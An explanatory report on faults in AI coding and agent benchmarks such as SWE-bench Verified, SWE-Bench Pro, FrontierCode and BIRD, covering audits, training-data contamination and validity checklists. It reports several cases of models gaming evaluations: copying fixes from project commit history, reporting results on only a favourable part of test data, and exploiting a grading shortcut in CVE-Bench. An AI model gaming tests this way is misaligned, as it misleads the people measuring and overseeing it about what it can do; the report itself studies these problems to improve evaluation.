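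Even a full test suite can miss a bad patch. Suppose a shop's software crashes when a customer orders zero items, and an agent stops the crash by making the software ignore every order of fewer than two items. If the tests cover only orders of zero and five items, the patch passes even though the software now ignores orders of one item.

More tests could catch more wrong patches, but they must not reject correct ones. A test author who works from the reference solution, the fix that the developers accepted, can easily write tests that only that solution passes. Brand and Denain warn that this would make some tasks harder or even impossible.

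### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures reflected limits of the models or flaws in the benchmark. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and when one flagged a problem, another team checked it.

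Of the 138 tasks, 82 (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person. In 49 of those tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required a particular way of writing the solution. In 26, the tests were too wide because they checked for behaviour the task didn't ask for. The other seven had various other faults.

One task with narrow tests comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code and includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. In the issue, a user asked for pyreverse to read type hints, the notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds. The developers added this feature with a new function called get_annotation, and their tests load that function by name. The issue doesn't mention the name, so an agent that produces correct diagrams but calls its function something else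 gets an error and scores zero.

A task from SymPy, a program for doing mathematics, has wide tests. It concerns a function that finds numbers x for which xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a given number when divided by p. A user pointed out that the function sometimes misses x = 0. For example, 0⁵ and 289 both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17, but the function didn't list 0 as an answer. The developers fixed this problem and two others in one pull request, and their tests cover all three, but the task describes only the missing zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that problem correctly but failed tests for the other problems.

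The 59.4% figure applies to tasks that OpenAI chose because o3 had trouble with them, so it is a poor guide to the benchmark as a whole. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the full 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit 362 of the tasks. Since o3 solved those consistently, few of them are likely to have tests that reject most correct patches, but some may have tests that accept wrong ones, which an audit of only the tasks o3 had trouble with can't find.

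OpenAI's audit found more faults than Brand and Denain had estimated, even though they had judged strictly to get an upper limit. One likely reason is that six people read each task and a single objection triggered a further check, so OpenAI was more likely to notice a subtle mismatch between a description and its tests.

Faults on this scale matter most near the top of the leaderboard. If no agent could pass the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best result at the time. The six-point gain of the previous six months amounts to 30 tasks, and models could in principle have made all of it on faulty tasks by learning what the tests expect.

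### Signs that models remember the answers

OpenAI found evidence that models had learned some of those expectations in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a setting with a specific name, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. It could have learned this from Django's public release notes without seeing the benchmark. That kind of knowledge wouldn't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet, because no release notes would describe the fix.

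To test for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 could try different approaches over 15 turns, while a judging model rated how much task-specific detail each model revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the details away. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

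This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks and solutions. It doesn't show how much memory raised their scores, because OpenAI published examples but no count. OpenAI also reports, without giving figures, that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training. Results from older coding benchmarks give a rough idea of how large the effect can be. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two collections of short programming exercises. Models did much better on the exercises that most resembled their training data than on those that resembled it least, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Some of that gap may arise because common exercises are also easier.

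Contamination is hard to avoid in a benchmark built from famous open-source projects. Half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier, and their fixes have been public since then. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro until better tests were ready.

### SWE-Bench Pro and the July 2026 audit

The data company Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, while SWE-bench Verified uses only Python. Deng, Da and colleagues (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025) aimed to test longer and harder work of the kind companies do. The best model at launch, GPT-5, solved 23.3% of the public tasks.

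Scale also tried to limit contamination. The public tasks come from projects with strong copyleft licences, according to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro Public*. These licences require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to share it on the same terms, which may discourage AI companies from training on the code. Other tasks use private code from start-ups. When OpenAI ran its contamination test on SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

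Scores on the public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that followed. An automatic filter examined each task's instructions, tests and attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. AI agents investigated each one several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, before a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers judged each one.

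The agent review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI sorted the faults into four types:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require a detail that the task doesn't specify, as in the pylint example | Too low |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests check behaviour that the task omits and an agent can't reasonably infer, as in the SymPy example | Too low |
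| Misleading prompt | The task points towards behaviour that the tests reject | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only part of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch can pass | Too high |

In one misleading task, the description called for a single space in a piece of text, but the hidden test expected two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. An agent that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

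OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The true share could be higher, since neither the agents nor the engineers reviewed the 445 tasks that passed the filter. But the engineers could consult the filter's analysis, which might have made them more inclined to find a fault, although they had to form their own judgement first.

### How models passed broken tasks

The best model scored 80.3%, passing about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 56 broken ones. With the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks, the minimum is 105.

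Weak tests explain some of these successes. The agent review named low test coverage as the main fault in about 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark), and the engineers named it in about 69 (9.4%). Even if the model passed all of those, at least 26 other successes by the agents' count, and 36 by the engineers', were on tasks whose main fault should have made them harder to pass.

A model can pass such a task by luck or good guesswork, because overly strict tests reject many correct patches but not all of them. For example, an agent that follows a project's naming conventions may pick the name the tests require. A model can also reproduce the original fix from its training data. Some models copied the solution from the project's commit history, the record of every change to its code. The testing firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents for this reason in June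 2026, a month before OpenAI's audit appeared.

Broken tasks therefore affect agents' scores unequally. They penalise an agent that reads the instructions carefully and writes a sound solution in its own way, and can reward one that remembers the original code or knows where to find it.

Scores have continued to rise since the audit. Morph's *SWE-Bench Pro* lists a score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. If that score is for the original 731 tasks, the model passed at least 126 of the tasks the agents counted as broken and at least 175 of those the engineers counted as broken.

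### OpenAI's interest in the result

OpenAI sells coding agents, so it has a stake in which benchmarks people trust. Critics of the July audit noted that it came just after Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's AI company, overtook GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, according to Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026). OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had also scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro in Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with 64 to 84 on other benchmarks. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with a benchmark called DeepSWE, Codex rose from 65 to 76 points in the firm's overall index and passed Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

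OpenAI also has a commercial rivalry with Scale AI, the benchmark's owner. Meta, an OpenAI competitor, bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, and OpenAI wound down its work with the company, as Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reports.

These interests are a reason to check the audit, but they don't explain it well. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro eight months after Meta's investment, when the rivalry was already clear. It had also just criticised SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create. Artificial Analysis, which doesn't compete with OpenAI as a model developer, had dropped SWE-Bench Pro for separate reasons.

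Outsiders can't fully check the audit because OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task. Ganhotra makes this complaint about both of OpenAI's audits. With a list of the faulty tasks, anyone could recalculate existing scores without them and see whether the models' ranking changes. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish the results of its audits, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark.

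Scale released a second version of SWE-Bench Pro on September 22, 2026, with 642 validated public tasks, according to Morph. That is 89 fewer than before, and OpenAI considered many more than 89 broken. If Scale removed tasks without adding any, at least 111 of the 200 that the agent review rejected are still there. Scale may have repaired them or may disagree that they were broken, but nobody else can tell which without OpenAI's list.

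### Why people still use the benchmarks

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the older benchmark "Flawed", but the group still runs the 484 tasks it has validated on its own computers. AI companies also continue to report scores on these benchmarks, sometimes with a warning. Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it added a note about evidence of memorisation to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score, and that Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7.

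These benchmarks are still practical to use because their tasks are public, a program can grade them without human help, and the many existing results let people compare a new model with old ones. Before the July audit, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, added SWE-Bench Pro to its public dashboard. CAIS explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that models were nearing the ceiling of earlier tests and that the new one gave a clearer signal of advanced ability.

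The faults matter less when the gap between two agents' scores is large. If one agent solves 30% of SWE-bench Verified and another solves 60%, the difference is 150 tasks, far more than the 82 that OpenAI found faulty, so the second agent is almost certainly better at fixing bugs of this kind. If the two agents score 79% and 81%, the difference is ten tasks, and the second may simply remember more of the answers.

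### Would the maintainers accept the patches?

Even if every faulty test were removed, passing the tests would not show that a patch is good enough to use. Open-source projects have maintainers, who are responsible for the code and review each proposed change. They can reject a change that works if it is hard to read, duplicates existing code or causes problems elsewhere.

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR asked four maintainers of three projects to review patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks from those projects. The study covers 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know whether each patch came from a person or an AI. They decided whether they would merge it into the project's main code and gave their reasons.

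Maintainers' decisions are partly a matter of taste, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches. The projects had accepted all of these at the time, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Suppose an agent's patches pass the tests on 60 of 100 tasks, and maintainers would merge 25 of those patches. Its adjusted rate is 25% / 0.68, or about 37%, which is 23 points below its benchmark score of 60%.

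On average, the adjusted rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting every passing patch that maintainers considered at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, and the scores were still about half of the benchmark scores.

The maintainers often rejected patches for poor code quality, and GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than Anthropic's models. They also found patches that passed the tests but broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem, so some of the gap comes from weak tests.

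METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. Clearer instructions about a project's style might remove many of the maintainers' complaints. The maintainers also reviewed patches without the automatic checks that projects normally run. They may have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the human acceptance rate and widened the apparent gap. But they ignored missing tests, a common reason to reject a patch, which helped the agents.

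METR's maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a patch they would have accepted. This seems to contradict OpenAI's February audit, which found 49 tasks with tests that were too narrow. But OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests could reject a patch that works, while METR's maintainers asked whether they would merge the patches that the tests had rejected. A patch can work and still be too untidy to merge. METR's sample is also small and comes from three projects, which don't include pylint or SymPy.

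### A benchmark built around that question

Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark grades patches on whether a maintainer would merge them. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its first 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and agents have to infer much of what the maintainer wants by reading the code.

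Each task has a list of criteria. Some are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. A patch that meets every blocker gets a score based on the weighted total of all the criteria it meets, including minor ones such as readability. The graders combine several methods:

- Ordinary unit tests check whether the patch works.
- A language model can adjust the tests to fit an agent's choice of names, so a patch shouldn't fail as it would in the pylint task.
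- A program runs the agent's own new tests on the old code, where they have to fail. A test that passes before the bug is fixed can't have detected it.
- Limits on the files and number of lines changed catch patches that alter too much.
- A language model judges the quality of the code against written instructions.

The people who write each task also test its grading with a deliberately wrong solution, which should fail, and a correct but unusual one, which should pass. In their own analysis, Lu, Pan and colleagues found that FrontierCode accepts wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro does.

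Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness. If the user reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a closely related piece of code, for example, the agent should fix both. Scores fell for every model that Cognition compared:

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost | Score on version 2.0 |
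|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 9.1 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 10.5 | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 26.1 | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 19.0 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 21.2 | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 22.7 | 24.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 26.5 | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 24.6 | 19.3% |

On the new version, the gap between the best and worst models grew from about 11 points to 28, and SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth.

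These percentages aren't comparable with those on SWE-bench, because they are average scores that include credit for style, and because the tasks are harder. A score of 45.5% therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the model's patches.

FrontierCode deliberately tests requirements that the user doesn't state. OpenAI counted such requirements as a fault in SWE-bench when an agent couldn't reasonably infer them, and one task from FrontierCode's first version shows how hard that can be to judge. The agent has to write a function that prints warnings and use it for every warning in the program. When a warning was several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text, but the patch scores zero because a blocker requires the whole message to go through the function. The maintainer has a good reason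 for this requirement, since a later change to the function could split the message in two. Another maintainer might have merged the patch and tidied it up afterwards. METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted, so "mergeable" is a less fixed standard than a passing test.

Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 avoids one weakness of SWE-bench, its reliance on the fix that developers accepted. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, often because reviewers found subtle errors in the merged version. During one check, an AI agent found a security hole in the original code, which Cognition reported to the project.

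Cognition keeps the tasks private so that they don't end up in training data, but this also prevents outsiders from auditing them as OpenAI and others audited SWE-bench. Cognition also sells its own coding agent, Devin. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels that version of the benchmark "Not enough info".

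## How is the quality of a benchmark checked, and how much does it vary?

In its audits of SWE-bench, OpenAI had at least five engineers read each task under review, and few groups can afford that for every benchmark they use. A cheaper method is to score a benchmark against a list of good practices, using only its paper, website and code. Researchers can also re-solve a sample of tasks by hand, or have an AI agent search the tasks for faults. These methods find different problems. Scoring a benchmark against a list can show that its makers never reported a margin of error, but finding a wrong answer in the benchmark requires checking the tasks themselves.

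### Scoring against good practice

Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *BetterBench*, drew up 46 criteria for a good benchmark. They reviewed the literature on benchmarks in AI and other fields, and interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. The criteria follow a benchmark from its design to its maintenance:

| Stage | Sample criteria | Average score of 24 benchmarks, out of 15 |
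|---|---|---|
| Design | The makers define the ability they test and report how well people do | 10.8 |
| Implementation | The code is available, and a script reproduces the published results | 6.2 |
| Documentation | The makers describe the benchmark's limitations and explain their code | 10.1 |
| Maintenance | Someone has checked within the past year that the code works | 9.6 |

A benchmark gets 15 points for meeting a criterion fully, 10 for meeting it partly, 5 if its makers mention the issue without dealing with it, and 0 otherwise. Reuel and colleagues consider an average of 10 or more reasonably good. They report a design score and a usability score, which combines the other three stages:

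usability = (n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + n₃s₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the average scores for implementation, documentation and maintenance, and n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of criteria that apply. Suppose a benchmark averages 5 on ten implementation criteria, 12 on twelve documentation criteria and 15 on three maintenance criteria. Its usability score is (50 + 144 + 45) / 25, or about 9.6. The perfect maintenance score adds little because it covers only three criteria.

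At least two of the researchers scored each benchmark independently and then agreed on a result. The 24 benchmarks include AgentBench and 15 others for large general-purpose models. The multiple-choice test MMLU had the lowest overall average, 5.5. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scored 11.0. The developers of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini had reported results on both benchmarks without mentioning any difference in quality.

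The biggest weakness was reproducibility. Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the original paper's results, and another four had a script for only some of them. Fourteen gave readers no way to judge how much results varied by chance, because their makers neither repeated the evaluation nor reported any uncertainty.

Missing scripts can affect what a benchmark score means. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve the best published models on scientific benchmarks. The official code often lacked a clear definition of the measure, a fixed split between training and test data, or complete scripts. In a pilot with 12 tasks, agents gamed the evaluation on five, for example by reporting results on only a favourable part of the test data. For the main study, the researchers repaired the code and kept the test data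 away from the agents. Their auditors found no gaming in those runs.

### Does the test measure the ability it names?

BetterBench doesn't cover construct validity, which is whether a test measures the right thing, because judging this takes experts in each field. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) assembled 29 expert reviewers to examine the construct validity of benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, filtered them by keyword and with GPT-4o mini, and read the remaining candidates to arrive at 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models.

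For each benchmark, a reviewer recorded what ability the makers wanted to measure, what tasks they chose, how they scored the answers and what they concluded. In GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are school maths problems, and an answer counts only if it exactly matches the correct one.

Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning, so two benchmarks can both claim to measure it but test different things. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models.

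Of the papers, 53.4% gave some evidence that their benchmark was valid. The standard was low, since the makers only had to suggest that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier designs did.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight recommendations:

- Define the ability.
- Measure that ability and nothing else.
- Choose tasks that represent the whole range.
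- Explain the limits of any reused data.
- Prepare for contamination.
- Use statistics to compare models.
- Analyse the errors that models make.
- Justify the claim that the test is valid.

The third recommendation rules out some convenient sources of tasks. Problems from AIME, an American maths contest, are easy to collect and have known answers. But contestants can't use calculators, so the problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model could do well on them and still make mistakes with larger numbers.

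The second recommendation applies to AgentBench's database environment, where a correct query in the wrong format scores zero. Bean and colleagues suggest testing formatting separately and allowing retries, so that evaluators can tell whether a low score comes from trouble with databases or with the format.

Bean and colleagues also apply the checklist to GSM8K, which does fairly well. Its makers defined the ability it was meant to test, wrote new problems and compared models over several runs. However, they did not analyse the models' errors, and models later did much worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because the original ones had entered their training data. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school maths, but advise more caution in using it as evidence of general logical reasoning.

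The review covers only papers from leading conferences, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies release on their own. It also barely covers environments and graders, which cause many of the faults in agent benchmarks.

### A checklist for agent benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues defined task validity and outcome validity for agents and turned these ideas into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They based it on their experience of building benchmarks, faults that others had reported, and the 17 widely used benchmarks they collected. The checklist has ten items on task validity, thirteen on reporting, and others on outcome validity that depend on the type of grader.

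| Part | Sample item | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity | The agent can't reach the correct answers | It copies an answer instead of doing the task |
| Task validity | The environment stays the same after release | A website changes and a task becomes impossible |
| Task validity | A program can solve every task automatically | Nobody notices that a task has no solution |
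| Outcome validity, text matching | An agent can't pass by listing every possible answer | An agent that doesn't know the answer passes |
| Outcome validity, unit tests | The makers measure how much of the code the tests cover | A faulty patch passes |
| Outcome validity, judging model | The makers measure how often the judge is right | Wrong verdicts go unnoticed |
| Reporting | The paper gives the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing | Readers mistake free points for ability |
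| Reporting | The paper gives a margin of error | Readers mistake luck for a real difference |

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks, giving each benchmark one point for every item it met. Seven had at least one fault in task validity, seven had at least one fault in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Only Cybench, a set of computer security puzzles, met every item on tasks and outcomes. Only MLE-bench reported statistical significance, and only GAIA reported the result of a trivial baseline, a search engine.

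The number of failed items varies widely, and so does the size of the errors that the researchers measured or cited:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Task items failed, of 10 | Outcome items failed | Reporting items failed, of 13 | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes bugs | 0 | 1 of 2 | 9 | Wrong patches can pass on about 5% of tasks |
| SWE-Lancer | Does freelance programming jobs | 2 | 2 of 4 | 6 | An agent could score 100% without solving a task |
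| KernelBench | Writes programs for graphics chips | 2 | 3 of 3 | 6 | Scores 31 points too high |
| BIRD | Turns questions into database queries | 4 | 2 of 4 | 7 | 11.65% of reference queries wrong |
| Cybench | Solves security puzzles | 0 | 0 of 2 | 4 | None found |
| MLE-bench | Trains machine learning models | 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 | None given |
| GAIA | Answers questions using the web and files | 4 | 0 of 2 | 6 | None given |
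| tau-bench | Serves customers | 0 | 4 of 8 | 7 | An agent that does nothing scores 38% on airline tasks |
| WebArena | Uses websites | 6 | 5 of 10 | 7 | Scores up to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld | Operates a desktop computer | 2 | 1 of 3 | 7 | Scores 28 points too low on browser tasks |

The number of items a benchmark fails doesn't necessarily show how large its error is. WebArena failed 11 of the 20 items on tasks and outcomes, but its measured error is small. SWE-Lancer failed only four of 14, but one of those faults gave agents access to the files used to grade them, which could make its scores worthless.

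### Where the errors come from

The error in KernelBench comes from testing kernels on too narrow a range of inputs. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics chip, and the agent has to write one that gives the same results as an existing version but runs faster. The grader compares the two versions' results on random inputs. It varies the numbers in the inputs but not their size or arrangement in memory, so a kernel that works for only one arrangement can pass.

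The choice of test inputs can make a test useless. One task includes the function relu(x − 2), which returns x − 2 if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If all the test inputs lie between 0 and 1, the correct result is always 0, so a kernel that ignores its input and returns 0 passes. To measure the effect of such gaps, Zhu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini write extra tests, checked them by hand, and ran them on kernels from an earlier study. The share of correct kernels was 31 percentage points lower than the benchmark had indicated.

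In WebArena, some scoring errors come from the model that judges answers. In one task, the agent has to work out how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes. One agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the model marked this correct. Together with a weakness in the text matching, such errors raise scores by 1.4–5.2%.

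OSWorld's error instead makes scores too low. Some of its browser tasks use live websites, and the grader looks for particular elements on a page. By the time of the study, changes to the sites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks. The score of UI-TARS, then the best open agent on the benchmark, was 28 points too low on the browser tasks.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair a benchmark. In CVE-Bench, agents try to exploit known security holes in web applications. For one type of attack, the grader counted an attempt as successful if a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the command had not run. This raised scores by 32.5 points. For another, the researchers noticed that agents passed suspiciously often in trial runs. The agents had found a shortcut, and closing it lowered success rates by 10 points. Overall, the repairs removed an overestimate of 33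 points, which security experts confirmed.

This shows that the checklist can lead to large corrections. However, several of its authors had also built CVE-Bench, so they knew the code well and had good reason to fix it. An outsider working from a paper and a code repository might miss the same faults.

### Working out the answers again

A close reading can find many more errors in a benchmark, as audits of BIRD show. BIRD is a text-to-SQL benchmark, in which the agent turns a question in ordinary English into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The grader runs the agent's query and a reference query written by a person, and the agent passes if both return the same result. In a model report on BIRD, Zhu and colleagues put the share of wrong reference queries at 11.65%. An earlier audit by the company Arcwise had found errors in 32.3% of the tasks in BIRD Mini-Dev, a smaller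 set.

Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 263 of the 498 tasks in the same set (52.8%). In Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder benchmark, they checked all 121 tasks whose reference queries were public at the time and found errors in 76 (62.8%).

Their audit had three steps. An AI agent tested each reference query against the database and wrote a report on any problems. Two of the researchers then independently checked every task the agent had flagged, and the whole team discussed the cases on which they disagreed. Finally, they looked for the same mistakes in other tasks that used the same databases. They divided the errors into four types:

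| Type of error | Example | Share of BIRD's faulty tasks | Share of Spider's faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't match the question | The question asks for values above a limit, but the query includes the limit itself | 29% | 49% |
| The query misreads the data | An event has several budget entries, but the query doesn't add them up | 58% | 58% |
| The task relies on wrong background knowledge | A note says grades 1 to 12 means "K-12", which also includes kindergarten | 11% | 12% |
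| The question is ambiguous | The question asks for a doctor's diagnosis, which appears in two different tables | 30% | 24% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a task can have several errors. One BIRD task, for example, asks which driver in the French Grand Prix had the slowest time on the third lap. The reference query sorts the lap times as text, so a time of 11 minutes comes before one of 2 minutes. The question also doesn't specify the year of the race or whether to give the driver's name or number.

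Ambiguity affects 78 of BIRD's 263 faulty tasks, so even if ambiguous questions are not counted as errors, at least 185 tasks, or 37% of the set, are still faulty. For Spider, the figure is at least 48%.

These errors remained despite careful checks. For BIRD, two people wrote each query independently and an expert reviewed the result. The Spider team corrected 45% of its tasks in a first round of checks and only 5% in a second, so it must have seemed that few errors were left.

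### What correction does to scores and rankings

If a known share of the reference answers is wrong, it might seem possible to adjust the scores without fixing any tasks. Zhu and colleagues give a formula for this. Let p be the measured success rate and e the share of tasks with a wrong reference answer:

corrected success rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

The first term counts the agent's successes on sound tasks. The second counts its failures on faulty tasks as successes, assuming that the agent's answer was right and the reference answer was wrong. With a measured success rate of 70% and an error rate of 11.65%, the corrected rate is about 65%.

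The assumption is generous to agents, since an agent that disagrees with a wrong reference can also be wrong. The formula fails when more than half of the references are wrong. With an error rate of 52.8%, it lowers a measured score of 70% to 48.9% but leaves a score of 50% unchanged, so the agent with the higher measured score ends up behind.

Jin and Zhu corrected the tasks instead. They randomly sampled 100 of the 1,534 tasks in BIRD's development set, which Mini-Dev is drawn from, and found that 48 needed changes. They rewrote 41 reference queries and 19 questions, and in six cases also changed the database so that a wrong query would no longer return the right result by chance. They then ran 16 open-source agents on both the original and the corrected tasks.

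Twelve of the 16 agents scored higher after the corrections. The changes ranged from a 7% loss to a 31% gain relative to the original score, and the average agent moved five places in the ranking:

| Agent | Original rank | Rank after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

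CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%. After the researchers fixed the reference queries, it passed 12 tasks it had originally failed. On 11 of these, its original query matched the new reference, so the original grader had marked a correct answer wrong. Another agent, SFT CodeS-15B, lost points partly because it had made the same mistake as the human annotators on two tasks, and the original grader had accepted that mistake.

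The agents' rankings on the original and corrected versions had a correlation of only 0.32. Their ranking on the sample's uncorrected tasks had a correlation of 0.85 with their ranking on the full development set, so the sample itself wasn't unusual. With only 16 agents, though, the true correlation between the original and corrected rankings could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. Ranks also change easily when scores are close. GSR's score improved slightly, but it fell nine places because other agents improved more. CHESS's 19-point rise is firmer evidence than most of the changes in rank.

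Some of the change in the ranking comes from clearer questions rather than fairer grading. When the researchers fixed the reference queries by hand but didn't change the questions, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the fully corrected one.

### Having software look for faults

Jin and Zhu used an AI agent for the first step of their audit, and its results indicate how well software can find faulty tasks. The agent flagged 274 tasks in BIRD Mini-Dev, and the researchers confirmed errors in 228 of them, or 83%. On Spider, they confirmed errors in 89% of the flagged tasks. The agent also found 138 of the 161 faulty tasks that Arcwise's experts had identified. It cost 44 cents per task on BIRD and $1.11 on Spider.

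*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for agent benchmarks in science. Its program, BenchGuard, uses language models to compare all the parts of a task with one another, and can also use agents' attempts as evidence. In ScienceAgentBench, it found 12 faults that the benchmark's creators confirmed, some of which made a task impossible. In a set of 50 biology tasks that experts had already checked, it found 83.3% of the problems the experts had identified, and some they had missed. Checking all 50 tasks cost less than $15.

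At these prices, anyone can check an entire benchmark, and its makers can do so before publishing it. But software that misses about one in six known faults can't establish that a benchmark is sound. It also raises false alarms. If BIRD's makers had deleted every task that Jin and Zhu's agent flagged, they would have lost 46 tasks in which the researchers could not confirm the stated fault.

The largest automated audit so far covers 168 benchmarks in nine fields. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports critical faults in more than 25.7% of the tasks, including ambiguous instructions, conflicts in the environment and wrong answers. Expert reviews and independent reports of faults supported the findings. OpenAI estimated a similar share, about 30%, for SWE-Bench Pro, so the benchmark may not be unusually bad.

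Removing the flagged tasks changed the models' rankings and raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The increase is weak evidence that the flagged tasks were faulty, because removing any tasks that models often fail raises the average. The ranking changes are more informative because they show that the flagged tasks affected some models more than others.

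Software audits can also miss errors, because a language model may misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way as the agents being tested, or accept the same common misconception as the people who wrote the answers. Someone who knows the field still has to check the difficult cases.

### What a high checklist score leaves open

BetterBench and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist both give every item in a category the same weight. In BetterBench, comments in the code count as much towards usability as a script that reproduces the results. Under the checklist, seven benchmarks have faults in task validity. They include SWE-Lancer, on which an agent could score 100% without doing any work, and MLE-bench, whose only such fault is that its instructions don't state the versions of tools such as Python.

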